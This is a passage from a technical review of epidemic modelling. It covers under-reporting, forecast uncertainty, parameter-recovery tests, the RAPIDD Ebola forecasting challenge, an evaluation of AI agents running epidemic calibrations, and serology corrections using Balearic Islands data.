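The growth rate barely changes across the rows, while R0 more than triples. The product of β and the reporting fraction is close to 0.2 in every row, which suggests that the fits held the starting number of infections fixed, so only a higher β could make up for a lower reporting fraction. Infectious periods of a few hours are far too short for COVID-19, and outside knowledge of γ would rule them out. Even the growth rate is doubtful, because it implies that cases doubled about every 27 hours while the city was expanding its testing.

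### Hidden infections and the first peak

A constant reporting fraction leaves the growth rate unchanged, so Trejo and Hengartner (2020), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, conclude that modellers cannot estimate the fraction during exponential growth. *Data-Driven Mathematical Modeling Approaches for COVID-19* (2023) calls the attempt "hopeless" with the simplest models. It could only bound the fraction between about 0.004% and 100%, and recommends surveying a sample of the population instead. The scatter of the counts contains some information about reporting, but *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) found that estimators based on this scatter vary too much to be useful for reconstructing the epidemic curve.

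A hypothetical city of a million people illustrates what this means for the peak. Its epidemic has R0 = 2 and γ = 0.2 per day, so the growth rate r is 0.2 per day and infections double every 3.5 days. The city reports 10 new cases on day 0. Either 20% or 2% of infections are reported, without delay, and nobody changes their behaviour.

| | 20% reported | 2% reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New infections on day 0 | 50 | 500 |
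| Reports on day 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports on day 10 | 74 | 70 |
| Reports on day 20 | 525 | 380 |
| Day of the peak | 40 | 29 |
| Reports on the peak day | 7,000 | 700 |

If two cities report the same number of early cases but one has a tenth of the other's reporting fraction, its epidemic is ten times larger and therefore further along. An epidemic growing at 0.2 per day takes ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 days to grow tenfold, so the city with the lower reporting fraction peaks 11.5 days earlier. Both epidemics peak at about 35,000 new infections a day, so that city's reported peak is ten times lower.

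On day 10 the two sets of reports are within 5% of each other, well inside the normal scatter of case counts. By day 20 the hidden epidemic has visibly slowed, because 11% of the city has caught the disease. But if transmission had fallen by about 6.5% starting on day 10, the well-reported epidemic would have reached the same count. A modeller can estimate the reporting fraction from the slowdown only by assuming that people didn't become slightly more careful.

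Trejo and Hengartner made an assumption of this kind for eight countries in the Americas. They fitted one transmission rate per country to reports from March 2020 to May 2021 and estimated reporting fractions of 7% for Mexico, 19% for Peru and 31 to 44% for the others. They consider the figure for Mexico real because the model fits well and the range of plausible values is narrow, but neither is strong evidence. The model restarts from the latest reports at every step, so it can follow several waves with a single transmission rate. The narrow range depends on the assumption that this rate stayed constant through more than a year of changing restrictions.

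A close fit can also support a mechanism that does not exist. *Fractional Order or False Memory* examines SIR models with an extra parameter for "memory", the direct effect of an epidemic's past on its present course. The simulated data contained no memory, but when transmission changed during the epidemic, the fitted parameter indicated memory and the measure of fit strongly favoured including it.

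### A second wave after restrictions

Hidden infections matter even more for the next wave, because they determine how many people can still catch the disease. Suppose restrictions stop a first wave after 2% of the population have been reported as cases. If one in five infections was reported, 10% of the population have had the disease, but if only one in twenty was, 40% have. When the restrictions end, contacts return to normal and R0 is 2 again.

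The final-size equation gives the number of people that the second wave infects. Dividing the first SIR equation by S gives d(ln S)/dt = −βI. Recoveries occur at rate dR/dt = γI, so the right-hand side equals −R0 × dR/dt. Over a whole wave, everyone who catches the disease also recovers. If s is the susceptible share at the start and z the share of the population infected during the wave, then

ln[(s − z)/s] = −R0 × z, or z = s × (1 − e^(−R0 × z))

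*Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives this relation for a more detailed model and any starting share. With s = 1, it becomes the classical equation in *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*, which gives the 80% for R0 = 2 above. In this equation, z cannot be isolated with ordinary algebra, but it can be found by trial and error. For R0 = 2 and s = 0.9, z is 0.66, since 0.9 × (1 − e^(−1.32)) = 0.66. For s = 0.6, z is 0.19.

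| | 20% reported | 5% reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected in the first wave | 10% | 40% |
| Effective reproduction number when R0 returns to 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Initial doubling time of the second wave | 4.3 days | 17 days |
| Infected in the second wave | 66% | 19% |
| Reported in the second wave | 13% | 0.9% |

Two simulations can fit the first wave equally well, yet one may predict nearly seven times as many reported cases in the second wave as in the first, and the other half as many. Only measuring the fraction of infections that are reported can show which prediction is right before the second wave starts.

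Once a later wave has started, its growth rate helps show how many people are immune, but only if we know how far contacts have returned to normal. An effective reproduction number of 1.2 fits a population with 40% immunity and normal contacts, but it fits equally well if only 10% are immune and caution is keeping R0 at 1.33. In the second case, most people are still susceptible, and the wave would grow much faster if contacts returned to normal.

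Both calculations assume that people mix evenly and take no precautions in the second wave. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* replaces the constant β with β₀ × e^(−αI), so transmission falls as infections rise. The wave then infects fewer people than the classical equation predicts for the same β₀.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Even the growth rate r is estimated with some error, and the effect on the forecast compounds. If the true r is 0.20 per day and the estimate is 0.22, the forecast is too high by a factor of e^(0.02t) after t days. The forecast is 15% too high after one week, 32% after two and 75% after four. After eight weeks of continued growth, it would be about three times the true value. In the example with R0 = 2, a 10% error in r in either direction moves the peak by about four days.

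The error matters most when control measures leave growth close to zero, because a small difference then decides whether there is a peak at all. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at rate q per day and leave it at rate p. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of them remains exposed to infection. Infections eventually fall only if

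β × p/(p + q) < rate of recovery and death

Infections slow as confinement takes hold, whether or not this condition is met, so a slowdown does not mean that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and got typical values of β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, with a combined rate of 0.021 for recovery and death. With these values, active cases eventually grow by 2.2% a day in their formula. If p is 0.003 instead, cases eventually fall by about 0.1% a day. The two curves differ by only 6% after 18 days of confinement, the length of the Spanish record, but by a factor of 2 after 60 days and a factor of 8 after 120.

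The full fit gave a 26% chance that active cases would peak under the restrictions in place when the data ended on 29 March. Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, and active cases peaked around 18 April. Castro and colleagues think the closure may explain the peak, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Their fitted rates also imply an R0 of 20, far above the usual early estimates of 2 to 4, probably because official records counted people as active cases long after they had stopped being infectious. Castro and colleagues warn that fitted parameters in simple models are not direct measurements of the disease.

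Castro and colleagues found that forecasts were uncertain even without errors in the data. When they fitted their model to noise-free data generated by its own equations, using only the growth phase, a wide range of futures remained possible. The true parameters meant continued growth, but the fit still gave a 3% chance that the epidemic would be brought under control. Forecasts were also uncertain after the peak. A fit to Spanish data up to 18 April became inaccurate after about two weeks, and a fit to data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months for the date when active cases would drop below 1,000. Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters should give probabilities rather than a single date.

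### Chance, timing and averaged curves

A stochastic simulation adds uncertainty even when every parameter is correct. Morris, Maclean and colleagues (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, show that in a large population, chance in the first infections mostly moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The shift is

τ = (ln W − ln E[W]) / r

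where W measures how far the early epidemic got ahead of or behind its average course, and E[W] is its mean. In the SIR model with one initial case, W follows an exponential distribution if the outbreak survives. The logarithm of such a variable has a standard deviation of 1.28, so with r = 0.2 the peak date has a standard deviation of 1.28/0.2 = 6.4 days. The middle 90% of runs peak over a span of about 20 days.

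Just after a disease arrives, chance in the first infections makes it hard to predict when the epidemic will peak. This uncertainty shrinks quickly as the outbreak grows, and is small once a city has hundreds of cases. The standard deviation of the peak time is about 3 days if the simulation starts with 10 infectious people, and less than a day if it starts with 100. The uncertainty remains larger when a few people cause most of the transmission. Modellers can account for it without running the simulation thousands of times. In *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions*, Curran-Sebastian, Pellis and colleagues (2023) calculate the probabilities for the early, random phase and then use ordinary differential equations to carry them forward to the peak.

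In outbreaks that stay small, chance affects the size as well as the timing. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks in which each case infects fewer than one other person on average. When that average is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean. With an average of 0.8, for example, an outbreak that starts from one case has a mean size of 5 and a standard deviation of 13, and better parameter estimates cannot reduce this spread.

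Random timing also flattens the average of several runs, because the runs peak on different dates. In the SIR example with one initial case, the average curve's peak is nearly a fifth lower than a typical run's. A modeller who calibrates by comparing the average with the single real curve may therefore choose too high a transmission rate to make up for the lower peak.

Percentile bands can understate an epidemic's peak because they usually come from sorting the simulated values separately for each date. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary island whose million residents know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000 infections, but the bands suggest a peak of 2,000 to 3,000.

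Juul and colleagues found the same effect in simulations that projected Denmark's daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020. If the bands represented peaks correctly, about 25% of the simulated peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their date. The actual share was 67% in simulations that assumed Danes stopped distancing, and 54% and 38% under milder assumptions. To avoid this, modellers can rank whole curves and plot the most central ones, show the distribution of peak heights, or count the runs in which something important happens, such as hospitals admitting at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days.

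### What makes prediction easier

Castro and colleagues tried to determine nearly everything from one short series of data, but forecasters often have more information. Contact tracing can supply the generation interval, which lets them convert a growth rate into a usable estimate of R0. For a disease that returns every year, earlier seasons also show roughly when to expect the peak. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) combined data from past seasons with an SIR model for hospitals in Santiago, Chile. This method predicted the peak date at least two weeks ahead in every hospital. Its estimates of the peak's size became reliable only later, after the curve had accelerated and then begun to level off.

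Seasonal knowledge can also help with a new disease. In Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, projections of the final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. Because the mosquitoes that spread Zika decline sharply from May, forecasters could assume an earlier turning point. With that date fixed, the projections stabilized as data accumulated, and they came closer to the final estimate as the assumed date approached the real one. However, forecasters can't use this method to detect a wrong date, and a respiratory virus that spreads all year has no seasonal decline on which to base one.

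*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) suggests fitting one shared infection curve to cases, hospital admissions, deaths and wastewater data by adding their log-likelihoods. This would help distinguish a real rise in infections from a change in testing. The combined data still can't determine the size of the epidemic on their own, because each series has its own unknown multiplier, such as the reporting fraction for cases or the infection fatality ratio for deaths. At least one of these multipliers has to come from another source.

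Many of these unknowns matter less in short-term forecasts. If the reporting fraction is constant, next week's reports depend on this week's reports and the growth rate, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how many infections are unreported. In the city example, a tenfold difference in the reporting fraction changed the reports on day 10 by about 5%. Chance still matters when numbers are small. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (Boudreau and St-Onge, 2026) calculates the probabilities of successive weekly case counts directly from a branching process with incomplete reporting, which replaces large numbers of simulations for short-term forecasts.

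### When behaviour responds to the epidemic

The remaining difficulty is that people react to the epidemic, which changes the transmission rate that modellers have just estimated. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, tried to forecast this reaction as well. In their model the transmission rate is β₀(t) × (1 − x), where β₀(t) varies with the season and x is the share of people who keep their distance. This share rises or falls depending on whether the benefits of distancing outweigh its burdens, given how many people are infectious and how many others comply. Four parameters describe these incentives.

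Hong and colleagues fitted the four parameters to hospitalisation data from the first year of COVID-19 in four US states. In Texas, Arizona and California, their forecasts from 120 days of data had errors 31 to 56% lower over the next 60 and 90 days than those of the same model without behaviour. That model was easy to beat, because it predicted a rapid decline in all three states and missed the resurgence. In Colorado, where seasonality alone produced a second wave, modelling behaviour made little difference. The California forecasts did well for two or three months, then missed the timing and height of the second peak.

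Tests on simulated data show why incentives are hard to estimate from an epidemic curve. Hong and colleagues simulated six patterns of behaviour, and the model matched all six curves about equally well. In the two patterns with a single large peak, the four estimated parameters were far from their true values, with errors adding up to more than 3, compared with about 0.1 or less in the other patterns. The forecasts were still accurate because many sets of incentives lead to the same single peak. Near the boundary between two patterns, the estimates were close to the true values, but the typical forecast could miss later peaks.

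When the model was fitted to 90 days of real data from California, the fitted incentives implied one peak followed by a decline, but with 120 days they implied a series of shrinking waves. The model also had no separate term for government orders, so a new lockdown could affect the forecast only after it had begun to change the hospitalisation data.

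## Tests on simulated outbreaks whose true course is known

Modellers use parameter-recovery tests to check their methods on simulated outbreaks, where they know the exact number of infections. That number is never known for a real epidemic, so they cannot fully check their estimates there. They choose the parameters of an outbreak, simulate it, and turn the infections into noisy, incomplete reports. Then they fit a model to the early reports as if the parameters were unknown, and compare the estimates and predictions with what happened in the simulation.

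*Inference and control of the nosocomial transmission of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* uses a simulated outbreak to test estimates of hidden infections. MRSA is a drug-resistant bacterium that many hospital patients carry without falling ill. The paper fits a model to the weekly infections in the simulated outbreak, then compares the estimated number of carriers with the actual number. In a real hospital, that comparison would require testing every patient.

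Modellers can also check a method's uncertainty ranges by repeating the test on hundreds of simulated outbreaks. If the ranges are 99% intervals, about 99 in 100 should contain the true value.

### Cumulative counts and false precision

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, many modellers fitted models without randomness to cumulative case counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested this practice on 1,500 simulated outbreaks in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. Each outbreak lasted 39 weeks and began with 10 infected people in a population the size of Guinea's, with an R0 of 1.4 and a reporting fraction of 20%. They simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise. In a week with 100 expected reports, the standard deviation of the number of reports was 10, 46 or 71, depending on the level.

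King and colleagues fitted a non-random version of the same model to each outbreak twice, once using weekly counts and once cumulative counts. They fixed the incubation and infectious periods at their true values. On average, the estimates of R0 were about right with both kinds of data. But with cumulative counts, the 99% intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time.

The intervals were too narrow because errors in cumulative counts are not independent. Suppose a laboratory reports 10 cases too many in week 5. Only one weekly count is wrong, but all 35 cumulative totals from week 5 to week 39 are 10 too high, and the fit treats them as 35 independent observations. Cumulative curves are also smooth, so the fit greatly underestimates the noise. A model without randomness makes forecasts even more overconfident because it leaves out the chance events that make each later week harder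 to predict.

The same thing happened with real data. For Liberia, a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts gave a 95% interval for R0 of 1.7 to 2.2. The deterministic model fitted to cumulative counts gave a narrower interval of 1.9 to 2.1, which probably overstates the precision of the estimate. King and colleagues conclude that modellers should never fit cumulative counts and should usually prefer stochastic models. The stochastic model was practical to run, since calculating a likelihood curve for R0 took only about 34 processor hours.

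### When each estimate becomes reliable

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, asked how much a modeller can learn by each day of an outbreak. They used an SIR model with three unknowns: the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the share of people susceptible at the start. In their main example, 60% of people are susceptible at the start, infections at first double about every 1.3 days, and the outbreak peaks around day 9, with 24% of the population infectious. The modeller knows the testing rate and sees the number of positive tests each day.

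For each quantity, Case and colleagues calculated how much more probable the true value became once the modeller had seen the data. The growth rate was by far the quickest to learn. After five days, its true value was more than 25 times as probable as before. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true date and height of the peak were also more than 20 times as probable, but this is less useful for prediction because the peak had already arrived.

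R0 and the final size took much longer to estimate, because many combinations of the three unknowns give the same early growth. As the outbreak levels off, the data rule out combinations that put the peak at the wrong time or height, but many remain. Only the decline reveals the recovery rate, which then helps narrow down the other two.

Case and colleagues compared 10 and 40 observations spread evenly over the same period. The extra observations added little information if the period ended before the peak, but they helped considerably over longer periods.

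Smaller outbreaks were harder to learn from, even though they provided more days of data before the peak. In a quarter of the parameter combinations that Case and colleagues tried, data up to the peak slightly lowered, on average, the probability assigned to the true share of people susceptible at the start. More effective control measures make outbreaks smaller, so their effect is harder to estimate.

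The known testing rate made the task easier than it would be in a real epidemic. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* treats the reporting fraction as unknown too. The fraction could not be determined even from a complete simulated epidemic, because many combinations of transmission rate, reporting fraction and prior immunity produced the same growth rate and the same final number of reports. The estimated growth rate was 0.346, close to the true 0.333, but its 95% interval (0.344 to 0.349) did not include the true value.

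### The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge

King et al. and Case et al. each tested their own fits. A blind test, in which only other people know the true course of the outbreak, is harder. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found 66 modelling publications on that epidemic. Some estimated R0 from the same data at about the same time but got different results. The review suggested running the models in a common testing environment to investigate such differences.

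The RAPIDD challenge, named after the US research programme that organised it, tested forecasts of four simulated Ebola outbreaks in Liberia. From September to December 2015, eight teams formed by 16 academic groups and US government agencies made the forecasts (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*). The organisers generated the outbreaks with an agent-based model that represented households, hospitals, treatment units and safe burials. They then added errors and gaps meant to mimic data collection and reporting in the real epidemic (Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, a companion paper with the same main title).

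For each outbreak, the teams submitted forecasts at five points, typically two during the rise, one near the peak and two during the decline. They knew there would be control measures, but not which ones, how strong they would be or when they would start. The table shows the average percentage errors in forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The last column is for a simple statistical model that extrapolates from the three most recent weeks.

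| Outbreak | Data | Median team | Mean of all teams' forecasts | Simple extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, controlled | Detailed, little noise | 24% | 13% | 31% |
| 2, controlled | Intermediate | 48% | 39% | 37% |
| 3, controlled | Poor, noisy | 63% | 51% | 124% |
| 4, uncontrolled | Poor, noisy | 24% | 16% | 35% |

Across all four outbreaks, the mean of the teams' forecasts had an error of 30%, compared with 40% for the median team and 57% for simple extrapolation. In outbreak 2, however, extrapolation did slightly better than the mean forecast. After the challenge, Viboud and colleagues calculated a weighted average that favoured teams with accurate earlier forecasts, which reduced the overall error to 27%.

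Predictions of the whole epidemic were very poor at first. At the first forecast point, errors in the predicted final size ranged from 260 to 800%, and predictions of the peak's height ranged from 0.15 to 600 times the true value. The teams' estimates of the reproduction number ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, although the organisers had set it between 1.5 and 1.6 in every outbreak. At the second point, just before the peak, estimates of the final size were within 20% of the true value, but this was late for deciding how many treatment beds to build.

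In outbreaks 1 to 3, the median error in the peak date was zero weeks, but this includes forecasts made after the peak, when the date was largely visible in the data. In outbreak 4, the median error was eight weeks. Control measures never stopped this outbreak, but noise produced a false dip in reported cases at the fourth forecast point. Most models fitted the dip as a fall in transmission and predicted a peak that did not occur.

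Yet the short-term errors for outbreak 4 were among the lowest in the challenge. A team that judged its model by its forecasts for the next few weeks would have had little warning that the peak date it predicted was wrong.

The teams were also overconfident. They had to give a range for each weekly forecast that would contain the true value half the time, but on average the ranges contained it 39% of the time. Individual teams' rates varied from 0 to 83%. One team's ranges had an average width of 160% of its central forecast, while the two narrowest sets averaged 10%.

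More complex models were not more accurate. The best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters, fitted only to the most recent part of the outbreak so they could adapt when transmission changed. But the least accurate model was also simple, a logistic curve with two parameters that improved significantly when its developers added a third after the challenge. Teams that studied the patient data and situation reports did better, although Viboud and colleagues note that these teams may simply have put in more effort.

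The organisers also compared the teams with the agent-based model that had generated the outbreaks, which would be impossible in a real epidemic. People who did not know the hidden parameters or the added noise fitted this model to the noisy data. Its short-term error was 24%, only slightly better than the weighted average of the teams. It also failed to predict that cases in outbreak 4 would rise again after the dip. So even a model with the right mechanisms can miss a later rise if the case reports are bad enough.

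These results come from only four outbreaks, each a single run of a stochastic simulation. Other researchers have since reused these outbreaks. For example, *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* used all four to test a way of combining models. However, the true curves are now public, so later tests are no longer blind.

### AI agents that run calibrations

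Recent work uses simulated outbreaks to test how AI agents operate epidemic software. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) built tools that let an agent use Epydemix, an open-source Python library for stochastic compartmental models. The agent looks up the available models, writes a short settings file, has the software check it for errors, runs the simulation and requests a summary. Each run saves its settings and results in a folder, so a person can check or repeat it.

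Gozzi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, five tasks. It attempted each task five times with the new tools and five times with only the ordinary library and its documentation, which made 50 sessions. Two tasks involved calibration to a simulated outbreak:

- **Calibration.** The agent simulated 120 days of an SIR epidemic among 100,000 people, with a transmission rate of 0.35 and a recovery rate of 0.1. It then used approximate Bayesian computation to estimate the transmission rate, and afterwards both rates together.
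- **Calibration and projection.** The agent simulated 90 days of an epidemic among 500,000 people and estimated the transmission rate, whose true value was 0.12. It then projected the next three months with and without an intervention that cut this rate to 0.03 for about seven weeks.

The other three tasks were comparing the timing of interventions, finding the best dates for a school closure, and estimating the risk of measles at different vaccination rates.

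Gozzi and colleagues measured time, cost, the number of steps and the amount of text the agent produced, but they do not report how often the agents succeeded. With the new tools, the median calibration session took 156 seconds instead of 214, and calibration with projection took 119 instead of 226. The school-closure task took about twice as long with the tools, because the agent ran and documented each of 18 closure dates separately. They say that a systematic evaluation would need an agreed set of tasks with measures of correctness.

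Even a perfect success rate on these two tasks would show that the agent can use the software correctly, but little about how well it can predict. The instructions contained the true parameter values, and those for the projection task required the agent to confirm that its estimate was reasonably close to 0.12. The data were also unusually informative because they included every infected person and, in the calibration task, continued far beyond the peak, which comes after about a month with those parameters.

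The projected peak could not be checked against a true one, because the task's instructions required the agent to stop the original simulation on 31 March. Running that simulation past early May would easily have allowed the comparison, since the epidemic peaks then under the task's parameters, about five weeks after the calibration data end.

In a separate exercise on vaccination in Italy, the results depended heavily on choices that the instructions left open, such as the vaccination rate, which was described only as "high". In four sessions with the tools, the peak number of occupied hospital beds under this strategy ranged from 1,090 to 45,161. The agent set the rate at 0.5% of people a day in the session with the highest peak, and at 1.0 to 1.3% in the others. In all four sessions, the strategy still kept hospitals below their capacity of 55,000 beds.

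### When the fitted model matches the generator

A parameter-recovery test is easiest to pass when the same model generates and fits the outbreak, because the fitted model then contains every mechanism that shaped the data. A model fitted to a real epidemic never does. *A Bayesian Outbreak Detection Method for Influenza-Like Illness* calls using the same model for both steps an "inverse crime" and avoids it by generating the data with a related but different model.

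The two calibration tasks for AI agents and the study by Case and colleagues used the same SIR model to simulate outbreaks and to fit them. In the study by King and colleagues, the two models differed only in their randomness. A method that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real epidemic, so the problem with cumulative counts is serious. Success is weaker evidence, because real epidemics may differ from the model in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

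The RAPIDD challenge was more demanding, since most teams used models very different from the one that generated the outbreaks. But the teams knew which published model that was and had received practice data from it. The organisers had also decided in advance what could happen in the outbreaks. For example, all four included safe burials, treatment units and people changing their behaviour in response to the disease.

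Modellers can check how well a fitted model matches a real epidemic by simulating outbreaks from it and comparing them with the reported cases. King and colleagues did this for Ebola and found that, in Guinea and Liberia, case counts in successive weeks were more alike than in nearly all of 500 simulations. One likely reason is that the disease flared up in scattered local hotspots, whereas the model assumed that everyone in a country mixed evenly. Intervals that are reliable for outbreaks simulated from this model may therefore be wrong for the real epidemic.

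Modellers also choose the reporting fraction in a simulated outbreak, so they cannot learn from the simulation how many real infections went unreported. King and colleagues could not estimate the fraction from the real Ebola reports, so they fixed it at 20%, the value they had used in the simulations.

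## Estimating total infections and checking the estimate

Modellers need the calibration factor, the number of infections per reported case, to choose between simulations that match the same reported cases but predict different next waves. They commonly estimate it in four ways. In the table, C is the number of reported cases, D the number of deaths, N the population and π the share of people with antibodies from a past infection.

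| Method | Calibration factor | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit a scale parameter α that turns simulated infections into reports | 1/α | Something other than the reports fixes the size of the simulated epidemic, and α stays constant |
| Divide deaths by the infection fatality ratio (IFR) | D / (IFR × C) | The ratio suits this population, and nearly all deaths are counted |
| Multiply the shares of people who pass each step from infection to report | 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) | Each share describes the people who passed the previous step |
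| Measure antibodies in a sample of the population | N × π / C | The sample is representative, and the test detects past infections correctly |

Eguíluz, Fernández-Gracia and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of Secondary Infection Waves of COVID-19 in an Insular Region*, used a scale parameter in an agent-based model of the Balearic Islands. If Yᵢ is the simulated number of infections on day i, yᵢ the official number and n the number of days, the best α is given by

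ln α = (1/n) × Σ ln(yᵢ/Yᵢ)

This makes α the geometric mean of the daily ratios. If the simulation has 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 infections on three days and the official figures are 50, 120 and 200, the ratios are 5%, 6% and 5%, so α is 5.3% and the calibration factor is 19. A simulation with ten times as many infections would fit equally well with an α of 0.53%, so the estimate depends on whatever fixed the size of the simulated epidemic.

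An estimate of total infections calculated from deaths depends on the infection fatality ratio. *A multiagent coronavirus model with territorial vulnerability parameters* (Magalhães, Guedes Pinto and Segura Angel, 2020) lists estimates of 0.66% for China, 0.7% for France and the city of São Paulo, and 1% for Spain and for Brazil as a whole. Spain reported about 27,800 deaths in its first wave. That implies 2.8 million infections, or 6% of the population, at a ratio of 1%, and 4.2 million, or 9%, at 0.66%. The Spanish ratio came from dividing deaths by the number of infections estimated from an antibody survey, so it can't be used to check that survey.

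Estimates based on deaths also have to account for the delay between infection and death, which was typically about 16 days in Spain. If infections double every 3.5 days, they grow about 25-fold in that time. Dividing today's deaths by the fatality ratio therefore gives the number of infections 16 days ago, which is about 4% of the current total. Modellers have to match deaths, reported cases and antibodies to the same group of infections before dividing one by another.

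Desta and colleagues got 18 infections per reported case in Toronto by multiplying through the steps. Errors in the steps multiply too, so if each of six shares is 10% too low, the calibration factor is 88% too high. Some modellers combine several steps into one number. For the Dhaka model in *An Agent-Based Model for COVID-19 in Bangladesh* (2022), Farheen, Shamil and colleagues chose the share of people with symptoms who get tested and test positive. They used different values for three periods, based partly on news reports about access to testing.

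An antibody survey is the most direct method, because it can detect infections among people who never had a test for the virus. *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality* reports that in New York State in late April 2020, about 10 to 20% of the affected population had antibodies, but only about 2% had tested positive. This implies 5 to 10 infections per reported case. Yet the paper's model assumes that 75% of infections went unreported, or only 4 infections per reported case.

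### The Balearic Islands

Eguíluz and colleagues simulated each of the islands' 1,095,426 inhabitants, with fixed homes and workplaces in 67 municipalities. They let the transmission probability change every week after 15 March 2020 and fitted the model to official figures up to 11 April, when the islands had 1,507 confirmed cases. With a latent period of two days, followed by four infectious days before the disease stage, the share of infections that were confirmed (α) was 5.4%, or 18.5 infections per confirmed case. This gives about 27,900 infections in total. With a latent period of five days and one infectious day before the disease stage, α was 10%, which gives about 15,100 infections. The two versions matched the official figures about equally well.

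The assumed start of the epidemic mattered far more. The first patient, a resident of Majorca, had contact with an infected person in France between 25 and 29 January, so Eguíluz and colleagues tried starting dates from 28 January to 7 February. They also tried adding undetected imported cases. In the simulations, a single infection on 7 February led to 3% of the population being infected, whereas 20 infections on 28 January led to 64%. The predicted second peak was about ten times as high as the first when the first infection was on 7 February, but no higher than the first when it was on 28 January.

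An antibody survey can show which of these versions is closer to the truth. The Carlos III Health Institute (ISCIII), a public research body, tested more than 68,000 people across Spain in three rounds between 27 April and 22 June 2020. The final report, ISCIII's *Estudio ENE-COVID* (2020), gives results for about 1,300 people in the Balearic Islands in each round. UPC's *Islas Baleares*, a web page from a technical university in Barcelona, gives 2,050 confirmed cases by 10 May and a true total of 3,556, estimated with a statistical model of the daily case counts.

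The table divides every estimate by the 2,050 cases confirmed by 10 May. For the two fitted versions, this assumes that few people caught the disease after 11 April, which is reasonable because the transmission probability fitted for the last week was zero.

| Estimate | Share of islanders infected | Infections | Infections per reported case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eguíluz and colleagues, latent period of 2 days | 2.5% | 27,900 | 14 |
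| Eguíluz and colleagues, latent period of 5 days | 1.4% | 15,100 | 7 |
| UPC | 0.3% | 3,556 | 1.7 |
| ISCIII, 27 April to 11 May | 2.3% (1.6 to 3.5%) | 25,200 | 12 (9 to 19) |
| ISCIII, 8 to 22 June | 1.4% (0.8 to 2.4%) | 15,300 | 7 (4 to 13) |

The survey rules out the versions in which at least half the islanders had been infected, along with their prediction of a small second wave. The estimate from daily counts is also too low, since even the bottom of the June range means about 8,800 infections. The survey doesn't show whether 5.4% or 10% of infections were confirmed by 11 April, because the first round is closer to one figure and the third round is closer to the other.

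The fitted factor of 18.5 falls to 14 here because the formula for α compares infections and reports on the same day, so it counts infections as missed even if they will be reported later.

### Correcting for test errors

The survey percentages are shares of people who tested positive, which is not quite the same as the share infected. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If p is the true share infected, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then the share testing positive, q, is

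q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

ISCIII used a rapid finger-prick test and, for people willing to give a blood sample, a laboratory immunoassay. The immunoassay's manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 100%. *Estudio ENE-COVID* (2020), ISCIII's report on a fourth round in November, combined 23 studies of the same assay and found a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 99.3% (95% interval 99.0 to 99.5%).

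A false-positive rate of 0.7% sounds negligible. But suppose 1% of 10,000 people have been infected. The assay then finds 91 of the 100 infected people and wrongly marks 69 of the 9,900 others as positive, so 43% of the positive results are false. If 20% have been infected, only 3% of the positive results are false. The table applies the correction to different survey results:

| Share testing positive | Estimated share infected | If specificity is 99.0% or 99.5% |
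| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0% or 0.6% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.1% or 1.7% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.5% or 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 10.0% or 10.5% |

The Balearic results are in the range where this matters. They come from the rapid test, for which ISCIII measured a sensitivity of 82.1% and a specificity of 100%. With these values, 2.3% testing positive means that 2.8% had been infected.

However, a specificity of exactly 100% is hard to reconcile with the results from the 51,958 people across Spain who took both tests in the first round. The rapid test was positive for 2,652 of them, but the immunoassay confirmed only 1,793. If the immunoassay detects about 90% of true infections, about 1,990 of the rapid-test positives were correct and about 660 were false, which is a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. Correcting for this rate lowers the Balearic estimate from 2.8% to 1.2% in the first round and almost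 to zero in the third.

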